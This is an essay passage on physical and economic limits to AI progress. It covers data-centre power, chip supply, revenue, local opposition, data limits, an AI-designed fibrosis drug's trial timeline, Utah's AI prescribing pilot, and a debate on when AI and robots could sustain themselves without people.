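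Companies have a strong financial reason to get power to their chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that each gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. Companies typically stop training frontier models on a chip design about 3.9 years after its release. If the hardware lost its value evenly over that time, a gigawatt of chips waiting for electricity would lose about $640 million a month. This somewhat overstates the loss, because companies can still use older chips to serve customers, but it helps explain why Abilene's developers planned to start with their own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Other operators may agree to cut their consumption at peak times, perhaps 1% to 5% of the year, in exchange for power they could not otherwise get. Epoch AI also says that xAI may have installed gas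 turbines before it had permits.

AI could take over much of the planning and paperwork. Wiring the buildings would require robots that can do an electrician's job, and the utility would still decide whether to connect the buildings to the grid.

### The companies that make the chips

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but one company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes the rest of the supply chain. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. TSMC and the memory makers depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which etch features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines.

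Buyers can avoid some of these companies. Those who can't get Nvidia's chips may be able to use Google's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that shipments of Google's chips reached about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the total computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. But TSMC makes Google's chips too. Huawei, which built up a separate manufacturing chain after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, supplied roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

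A company that wanted to replace TSMC would need ASML's machines and engineers with years of practice, both at least as scarce as what TSMC sells, so fabrication is a hard step to avoid. Several governments can also influence it. The US and its allies control where ASML's machines may go, and Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* notes that China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force.

The bottleneck in the chip supply chain shifts over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* identifies packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory, as the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. Industry estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* show TSMC's packaging capacity growing almost fivefold, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. By then, memory was probably the tightest constraint.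 Suppliers can apparently relieve a shortage within a year or two if they believe demand will last, but they risk their own money on factories that might stand idle if it doesn't.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is slower than the 3.75-fold growth implied by Genewein and colleagues' figures for hardware and spending (1.5 × 2.5). An individual company can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million AI chips in use at the end of 2025, counted in units of Nvidia's H100. If those three increased their computing power fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would need every AI chip in the world after about three years. After that,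 their computing power could grow only as fast as the world total.

### Why human customers matter

The owner of a one-gigawatt data centre has to earn back the $44 billion. If the computing hardware earns money for four years and everything else for 15, that requires more than $8 billion a year, not counting electricity and staff. If the hardware earns money for six years, it requires about $6 billion a year.

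So far, revenue has grown very fast. OpenAI's run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and then more than tripled in three months. It is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue even to double it in a year.

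Costs have grown as well. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in all of 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion that quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, 2026), so it spent about two dollars for each dollar it received. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November, roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI describes its growth as rapid.

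Investors cover losses like these because they expect much more revenue later, and they may be right. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write, was growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing three- to fourfold. On that estimate, chip supply limited sales more than demand did in mid-2026.

But spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long unless the rest of the economy grows too. The largest technology companies invested about $156 billion in capital in the first quarter of 2026, and projections for 2027 exceed $1 trillion. At 2.5-fold growth, $1 trillion in 2027 would become more than $15 trillion in 2030, about half of today's US economy. Investors could put in that much only if AI had already made the economy far bigger, which requires a great many businesses and individuals to find uses for it.

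Companies and governments can fund AI for a time without income from its customers. Google and Meta can pay for chips out of their advertising income, and a government could use taxes. That money also comes from people, and whoever controls it could spend it on something else. An AI that ran its own business would need buyers too. Human customers are therefore easy to replace only if somebody with a lot of money is willing to go without a return.

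### Local refusals

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and sided against data centres in 40 of them. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes as Democrats*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. In Piqua, Ohio, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners, who had backed a Meta data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community. Local electricity bills and pollution were major grievances (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

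It is too early to know how many of the affected projects will move and how many will be cancelled. When a single town refuses, moving seems more likely, because data centres don't have to be near their users. Epoch AI calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, whereas a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. The company loses time and has to find a gigawatt of power somewhere else. The town avoids the noise and local pollution, but its residents may still face higher electricity prices if the new site is on the same grid.

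States can do more than towns. In September, the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits. He then lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who wants a moratorium until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. A 6,400-megawatt project meant mostly for Anthropic is under construction in the state. A state can also make building more expensive without forbidding it. Texas's senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end data centres' sales tax exemption, whose projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

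Stanciuc quotes a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. If companies lost all of that capacity and could move none of it elsewhere, they would fall about eight months behind, assuming total capacity would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year. A restriction that lowered the growth rate every year would have a much bigger effect than this one-off loss, because the shortfall would compound.

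Companies might also run out of places to build. Epoch AI expects US AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of American electricity generation, but 25% of Japan's, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Many countries could host one or two huge sites, but few apart from the US and China could easily host the whole expansion.

More efficient chips won't solve the power problem while spending on chips keeps rising. Chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year, but computation per dollar has improved at a similar rate, so a dollar's worth of chips still uses about as much power. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year in value, its power use would rise from 30 gigawatts to about 470 in three years, close to the roughly 500 gigawatts that American power stations produce on average. The longer scaling continues, the more it depends on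 utilities and on the people who live near power stations and transmission lines.

### The data wall

Developers usually enlarge a model and its training text together, so the amount of text grows with roughly the square root of the computing power. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. At that rate, the need for text roughly doubles every year, which is faster than the amount people write grows. The point at which a company has used nearly all the good human text it can get is often called the *data wall*.

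One response is to make better use of the text that exists. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. The newer datasets came from broader collection and better filtering. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier model uses, and most of their tests were easy multiple-choice questions, so the ratio may be different for the best models. But much of what people call progress in algorithms may come from choosing better training data. Filtering should bring smaller gains as the remaining text gets cleaner.

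The other response is to replace human text with data that models generate themselves, through practice in simulations and in the real world. Genewein and colleagues think this may get AI companies past the shortage fairly smoothly. How much it would still require from people depends on the kind of data.

Training AI on data it generates itself requires the least human help in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answers and AI can also invent new problems. In other fields, people have to judge the answers or build a system they trust to judge them.

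Simulations let an agent practise cheaply, such as by running an imaginary company or controlling an imaginary robot. AI can write most of the simulation software. But a simulation of a cell or a factory is only as accurate as the measurements it is based on, and people still make most of those measurements and investigate when the simulation turns out to be wrong.

Interaction with users needs people by definition. It is valuable because users correct AI on messy work that has no automatic checker. It also requires their permission, which may be harder to get after disputes like the one over the enzyme discovery. Agents could learn some of the same things by interacting with each other, but it would be harder for them to learn what people want that way.

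Reinforcement learning can raise a model's ability a lot even when its initial training on text barely improves, so practice can make up for some missing text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, that were almost equally good at predicting text after their initial training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than the company's reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores are not perfectly comparable, because the index combines results from different test set-ups.

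### How much progress needs more chips

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) credits algorithms with most of the recent gains in ability. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that outsiders had generally assumed much larger training runs.

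A training run of 10^26 operations is very small for a new data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene can do 2 × 10^21 operations a second, so it could finish such a run in about 14 hours at full capacity, or a day and a half at 40%. Developers therefore don't need to build another data centre like Abilene to train another model of that size.

backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning. But it covers only "most" of the models, and a commenter on that post points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more computation to train. The highest estimate in Our World in Data's collection is 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Larger training runs may still give the very best models an advantage.

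Outside estimates of algorithms' share of AI progress have also risen. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, attributed about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models to larger scale. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithms now account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use give a more even split. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms accounts for 45% of the growth in effective compute, and a sixfold gain accounts for 58%.

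Even so, Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's budget is consistent with both statements. At an assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100 working at 40% of its capacity, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, or around 1.4% of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments, serving customers and a few larger runs. Having so many chips for experiments helped make the research good enough that training runs could stay small.

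If the world stopped adding chips, algorithms that improved three- to sixfold a year would still multiply effective compute by 59,000 to 60 million over a decade. They would probably improve more slowly, because researchers would have to share a fixed number of chips for experiments. Some algorithms also pay off only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this to matter little, but that rests on a guess that companies measure their algorithms' progress every few months. Training runs don't grow much in that time, so growth in scale can't explain much of the measured progress. Only the companies have the data to confirm this.

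More chips would speed up most routes to superintelligence, but they may not be necessary. The chips that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had at the end of 2025 could give each of 70,000 agents more than 50 H100s' worth of computing power. The agents would still need expert skills, and somebody would have to divert those chips from paying customers.

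## From an AI-designed drug to a treated patient

More computing power can produce more ideas for treating a disease, but someone still has to test them in people. Rentosertib, a drug from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, is a good test case because AI did much of the early work on it. The company hopes it will treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. About half of patients die within two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the decline without reversing it.

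If everything goes to plan, Insilico will get approval for rentosertib in September 2030, almost eleven years after its software identified the protein the drug targets.

### Finding a target and designing a molecule

Most drugs work by attaching to a particular protein, the drug's *target*, and changing what it does. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico's software looked for a target in IPF. The software combined measurements of patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records. Its top-ranked target was TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a way to treat IPF.

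People had limited the search beforehand to certain protein families and to new targets that a small molecule could reach. Other researchers had already linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, so the software's contribution was to combine existing knowledge in a useful way.

Insilico tested the software by training it on data from before a certain date and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies took up afterwards. This is a reasonable test of whether the software predicts the industry's interests, but a weaker test of whether the targets lead to drugs that work, because drug companies often choose targets that fail.

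A second program then designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose shape other scientists had measured with X-rays. Chemists made the most promising ones. The first batch attached well to TNIK but barely dissolved and broke down too quickly in liver extracts. Insilico used these results to improve the design and arrived at rentosertib about 18 months after it started looking for a target.

Insilico Medicine (2026) gives 2.5 to 4 years as the usual time for this stage, and *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives 3 to 5. Insilico's programmes now take 12 to 18 months on average, and its chemists make only 60 to 200 molecules per programme. Insilico has an interest in choosing a flattering comparison, but AI probably saved at least a year on rentosertib.

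### Testing it in cells, animals and people

In the laboratory, rentosertib stopped lung cells taken from three IPF patients from turning into cells that produce scar tissue. Researchers then scarred the lungs of mice with a chemical and gave them the drug for two weeks. By day 21, mice on the lowest dose had less than half the scarred area of untreated mice, and mice on higher doses had less than a quarter. In another test, rats inhaled the drug for 30 minutes a day for three weeks.

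Automation can help with some of this. Insilico Medicine mentions a separate study in an AI-driven automated laboratory, which found that blocking TNIK reduced some signs of ageing in cells. Laboratory robots can work through the night and handle many samples at once, though people generally still have to stock and repair them. Robots can't make a mouse's lungs scar or heal faster. A result in cells also doesn't establish that the drug slows ageing in people. Finding that out would probably take years of observation.

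Healthy volunteers were the first people to take rentosertib. After a test with a tiny dose, 78 people took part in a Phase 1 trial, which mainly tests a drug's safety and how the body absorbs and removes it. Some took a single dose of 10 to 120 milligrams, and others took the drug or a placebo daily for a week. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the process took 30 months from the start of target discovery to the end of these trials.

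The next trial, Phase 2a, was the first in patients. Insilico's own account, *AI Meets IPF*, says that 22 Chinese hospitals and clinics enrolled 71 patients within nine months, starting in June 2023. Three groups of 18 took different doses for 12 weeks, and 17 patients took a placebo. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. An improvement of about 80 millilitres is enough to matter to a patient.

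These results are promising, but the groups were small. The 95% confidence intervals run from 11 to 186 millilitres for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. The difference between the groups is about 119 millilitres, with a margin of error of roughly 125, so chance could still explain it. Zuojun Xu, who led the trial, cautioned in Insilico Medicine (2025) that larger studies would have to confirm the findings. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and it succeeded in that. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium among the rare side effects.

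Phase 3 is meant to settle whether the drug works. In the trial, 320 patients over 40 will take either rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. If the two groups are the same size and lung function varies as much as in the earlier trial, the margin of error will fall to about 40 millilitres. Insilico announced the trial in July 2026 and reported in September that it had dosed the first patient.

### Which delays come from biology

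Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, gives the company's timetable for the rest of the process. Together with the earlier dates, it makes a rough history of the drug from the end of 2019:

| Stage | Time | People in trials | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate molecule | About 18 months | None | Design, chemistry, tests in cells and animals |
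| First human trials | About 12 months | 78 healthy volunteers in the main trial | Safety tests before and during the trials |
| Gap before Phase 2a | About a year | None | Preparation and permissions |
| Phase 2a | 14 months | 71 patients | Nine months of recruitment, 12 weeks of treatment |
| Gap before Phase 3 | 25 months | A separate US trial planned for 60 patients | Analysis, talks with regulators, preparation |
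| Phase 3 (planned) | 39 months | 320 patients | 26 months of recruitment, 52 weeks of treatment |
| Filing and approval (planned) | 9 months | Patients who choose to stay on the drug | Preparing the application, then review |

The total is about 129 months. With the usual 2.5 to 4 years of early research, it would have been 141 to 159 months, so AI shortened the process by 9% to 19%. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says that after the early stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic." Even if AI had found the target and designed the molecule instantly, the process would still have taken 111 months.

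Drugs are also accumulating before the slower stages. Of the 31 candidate molecules Insilico has selected, 13 have permission for human trials and only rentosertib has reached Phase 3. Many of the others are newer, but a company that designs drugs faster than it can test them will have a growing backlog.

Waiting on biological processes takes up little of the 129 months. The two treatment periods total 64 weeks, or about 15 months. The animal tests and first human trials need some more time, and longer safety tests may have taken up part of the gap before Phase 3. But most of the remaining time went, or will go, to finding patients, organising trials and getting permission.

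Recruitment for Phase 3 is the longest single step. Insilico expects to need about 50 sites, so each would enrol roughly one patient every four months. In Phase 2a each site enrolled about one every three months, and at that rate 50 sites would finish in 18 months instead of 26. Opening 200 sites could cut recruitment to well under a year, even at the slower rate, if there were enough doctors to run them and enough eligible patients willing to join. AI could search medical records for suitable people and do much of the paperwork, but patients would still have to agree to take part.

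A year of treatment is harder to shorten. Enrolling more patients makes the average result more precise, but a three-month trial can't show whether the benefit lasts a year or whether a side effect appears in the tenth month. One possible substitute is a *biomarker*, a measurement that predicts how a patient will do later. In Phase 2a, blood levels of a protein involved in making scar tissue tended to fall most in the patients whose lungs improved. If such changes reliably predicted lung function a year later, future trials could be much shorter, but researchers first need long trials that measure both to find out whether they do. Phase 3 will collect data on patients' proteins, so it may help shorten later trials.

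For now, it is hard to test a drug without patients because every known substitute must first be validated in patients. Besides providing data, patients give consent, take the risk of side effects, and in a placebo-controlled trial accept that they may go a year without the new drug when their life expectancy is short.

Law and custom set the order of the trials, for good reason. If a company ran all the phases at once, hundreds of sick people would take a drug before anyone knew its safe dose. A government could also let patients buy rentosertib now, based on the Phase 2a results. They would get it four years earlier, but nobody would know any sooner whether it works, and it might be harder to recruit patients for a trial in which they could get a placebo.

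### When only the rules stand in the way

In the autumn of 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Although having software choose the treatment is new, the treatments themselves are already approved and doctors know how to use them, so the state can move much faster here.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which physician oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check only a weekly sample. The AI can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, and it must choose from treatment plans that people approved in advance. The pilot ends on 5 October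 2027.

Physicians' work per patient therefore shrinks in steps, each depending partly on experience from the one before. Nolla says that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That is useful evidence about ordinary patients but not about rare harms. If none of 100 patients suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These limits may be low enough for acne creams but would be too high for a drug that can damage the liver.

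Officials had to agree to all this, and some of them objected to an earlier pilot. Since January 2026, a system from another company, Doctronic, had been renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports that in an April letter, the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending that pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which reports that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. Nolla worked with the board before starting its own pilot.

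The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust a rule for a limited period, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that this requires the agreement of the agency that regulates the field. The office also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs federal review.

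So a rule can change within months if the right people agree, and different people can change it back. This makes permission much less predictable than the length of a 52-week trial, which doesn't depend on who is in office.

### Whether AI can form new concepts

Developing a drug for IPF requires contact with the physical world because nobody can predict well enough what a molecule will do in a human body. Genewein and colleagues discuss a more radical reason why superintelligence might need such contact. Today's models learn mostly from human writing, which already divides the world into concepts such as force, gene and enzyme. The *abstraction barrier* is the hypothesis that such models can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. If so, they might think faster and remember more than any scientist but never make a discovery that changes how scientists think about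 their field.

Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. The model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That is probably true, but it would also be true of a brilliant person locked in a library in 1600. Physicists reached relativity with the help of telescopes, clocks and two centuries of measurements, as well as new concepts. A fairer test would let the model use instruments and run experiments, which would show whether the problem was how it learns or only missing data.

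The hypothesis comes from Alexander Lerchner of DeepMind, who argues that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts because something that has experiences must first connect physical reality to symbols. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that Lerchner mainly argues against the claim that AI could be conscious. To conclude that AI is limited in what it can discover, one must also assume that only a conscious being can form new concepts, which seems doubtful. A system without experiences might still find a new pattern in sensor data, detect that it improves its predictions, and use it from then on.

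Some evidence suggests that AI can go beyond human ideas when people give it the rules. DeepMind's AlphaZero was given the rules of chess and Go, and became far better than people at both by playing against itself. But in physics and biology, scientists are still trying to find out what the rules are.

Rentosertib doesn't settle the matter, since an enzyme that promotes scarring is a human concept, but it does suggest that AI can do valuable research without crossing the barrier. DeepMind's bar for superintelligence covers only ten years of research, and in most fields, most decades produce no new concept as basic as force. A system that only recombined existing ideas, but did so extremely well, might therefore clear the bar on a large majority of problems. Genewein and colleagues also think that a large group of AIs could go well beyond human level even if none of them could cross the barrier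 individually.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Even an AI that forms excellent new concepts has to check them against reality. Genewein and colleagues call this the *embodied bottleneck*. Chemical reactions take time, heavy objects can only move so fast, and nobody can simulate an organism or the weather precisely over long periods. They suggest this could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of experimental science, particularly where AI needs better hardware to improve itself.

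How much experiments slow research down depends on how many have to happen one after another. Suppose a project needs ten rounds, each with 30 days of thinking and a 21-day test in mice. That takes 510 days. If AI does the thinking instantly, the project takes 210 days, about 2.4 times faster. AI could then shorten it further only by choosing better experiments. If it needed four rounds instead of ten, it would finish in 84 days. And if the ten tests didn't depend on each other's results, a laboratory with enough mice could run them all at once and finish in 21 days.

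Better choices could matter even more in human trials, because most of the cost of drug development comes from drugs that fail. If one candidate in ten succeeds, a company has to test an average of ten for each drug it brings to market. If AI raised that to one in five, the same patients, doctors and money would yield twice as many drugs, although each trial would take as long as before. We can't yet tell from rentosertib whether AI achieves this, since the drug may still fail.

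Only so many trials can run in parallel, because they compete for patients. With a common condition such as acne, researchers could compare many treatments at once. But IPF is rare, and a patient who joins one trial usually can't join another. If AI researchers had ten thousand good ideas for treating it, they would have to choose a few to test.

Simulation could get around this if it were accurate enough. Before testing rentosertib in cells, Ren and colleagues used patient data to simulate the loss of the TNIK gene in lung cells. The results supported their choice of target, but they still ran the laboratory tests. A simulated patient would have to reproduce the liver, the immune system and a year of slow scarring, including processes that biologists don't yet understand. But once someone had built one from enough experimental data, every later project could use it, so drug development might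 become much faster after a long period of slow experiments.

### Superiority in some fields before others

All this matters less in mathematics and software, where computers can test ideas directly. An AI could outperform whole organisations of mathematicians and programmers without laboratory experiments or the cooperation of patients.

In medicine, the DeepMind bar may be impossible to meet in full. It allows about a year for ten years' work, and a single 52-week trial would take that long even without the time needed to recruit patients and analyse the results. An AI could still do much better than human experts, who face the same delays, by choosing the right drug at the first attempt. But it would probably be two or three times as fast as they are, rather than ten times.

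A system could therefore be superintelligent in mathematics and software years before it was superintelligent in medicine. Whether people would call it a superintelligence at that point depends on how many exceptions "virtually all tasks" allows. The order in which it gains these abilities matters more than what it is called, because a system far ahead in software could already be very powerful before the results of its first clinical trial were in.

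## An industrial base that could run without people

An AI could be far better than people at software and still depend on them completely, because people run the power stations, mines and factories that keep its chips working. In January 2026, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra described the end of this dependence in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defines a *self-sufficient AI population* as AI systems, together with the machinery they rely on, that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

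Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, expects it to take much longer, with a median of 50 years. He puts the chance that it happens within 20 years below 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%. The two debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026).

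### What the machines would have to do

Electricity would be the most urgent problem. Chips can last for years, but a power grid with nobody to operate it or deliver its fuel would probably start to fail within days. Robots would have to run and repair the power stations, the grid and the data centers. They would also have to repair each other, which would require factories that make spare motors, batteries and sensors.

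Growth would be harder than survival. At first the AIs could run more copies of themselves by making their software more efficient, but eventually they would need more hardware. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and construct new buildings and power sources. To keep going for centuries, the AIs would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

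An AI capable of all this might still not be self-sufficient, because somebody has to put it in charge of enough machines first. If everyone died while power stations still relied on people for maintenance, even a brilliant AI might not get enough robots built in time to take over. So the date when AI could be self-sufficient depends on when utilities, mining companies and chip makers decide to automate, as well as on what AI can do.

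Cotra expects them to do so quickly. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities, because AI companies could take over the work of any supplier that was slow to automate. That is plausible for software and chip design but seems optimistic for power stations and mines, which have other owners and regulators, and whose neighbours may object, as the votes on data centres suggest.

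### Whether robots lack brains or bodies

By 2026, humanoid robots could do some narrow factory jobs well. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots from the Chinese company Aitu that separate pieces of fabric with a 97% success rate, but only for one kind of product and one type of fabric. Another company's robot completed 2,283 tasks in an electronics factory in eight hours without an error. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, says humanoids still can't run a whole production process without people.

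Homes are harder for robots because they are all different. When robots from the California company Figure tried household tasks such as making beds and folding towels in 30 unfamiliar homes, they completed 56% of trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a large part of the problem, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right amount of force. Robots can dance relatively easily but struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra thinks the software that controls the body is the bigger problem, as she believes it was with self-driving cars.

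Figure's results support Cotra's view. A version of its model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour completed only 9% of the trials, so better training greatly improved performance. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives older evidence for the same view. Human operators have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery, and amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-fingered hook. If a person can do a job with such crude equipment, a good enough AI should be able to as well. But people mostly used remote-controlled machines where nobody could be there in person, so these cases are weak evidence of whether robots would be cheap enough for ordinary work.

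Touch may still be a special case. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that nobody yet has sensors that can record what a hand feels, so there is little data to train on. Others reply that different sensors could make up for this, as lidar does for self-driving cars. Lee himself accepts that robots with poor hands could do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, because people could redesign machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

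Controlling a body might also take far more computing power than thinking does. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) presents a model of economic growth, named partly after the observation that many things easy for people are hard for machines. It assumes that replacing an hour of human physical work takes 10^21 operations, ten million times as many as an hour of cognitive work. In the model, people therefore keep doing physical work long after AI has taken over the rest. The 10^21 figure seems too high, since controlling one robot would take nearly 300 H100 chips at full capacity, or about $560 an hour at $2 per chip. Even so, if computing costs fell fourfold a year, as in one of Genewein and colleagues' calculations, the price would drop below $30 an hour in a little over two years.

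Lee's other main doubt is about hardware, because better software won't stop a motor from wearing out. He thinks a robot that needs repairs every few days, and whose battery lasts an hour or two, is a poor substitute for a body that works for decades and heals when it gets cut. Even simpler machines have spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels that bring people lunch, seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits are to blame. Robot makers recognise the problem too. AgiBot, the largest of them, calls building a prototype, manufacturing it in volume and maintaining it for years "entirely separate challenges" in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report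 rapid revenue growth* (2026).

### How fast the number of robots could grow

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee answered that manufacturing does become predictable at that stage, but repairs would still be difficult.

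Production has recently grown faster than that. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installations that year, and the firm's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) projects more than 50,000 for 2026, about three times as many. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that manufacturers had shipped over 38,000 by the end of September. The market research firm IDC (2026) expects about 510,000 a year by 2030, which would mean roughly 1.8-fold growth a year from 2026.

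If companies make 50,000 robots in 2026 and production doubles every year, they make 100,000 in 2027 and about 51 million in 2036. Total production by then comes to 50,000 × (2^11 − 1), or about 102 million. Other growth rates give different dates:

| Yearly growth in production | Year in which the total passes 100 million |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold, as IDC forecasts | 2038 |
| Twofold | 2036 |
| Threefold, as in 2026 | 2033 |

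If today's robots are the start of the trend, Cotra's ten years allow for about 100 million robots, the bottom of Lee's range. Reaching a billion would take only three or four more years if the number doubled every year.

Lee's point about repairs matters a lot here only if robots break down very quickly. In the twofold case, if each robot lasts a year, about half of the 102 million still work at the end of 2036. If each one lasts a week and nobody repairs it, only about a million do.

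The calculation's other weakness is that it counts every humanoid, although most don't yet do industrial work. In the first half of 2026, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, and only about 18%, or some 4,000 robots, went to factories and warehouses. Counterpoint found that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Counting only humanoids in industrial work would delay the twofold case by a modest two and a half years or so, assuming that factories go on buying more. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) suggests that, because companies have learned to build the robots in large numbers, the test is now whether they work reliably and cheaply enough.

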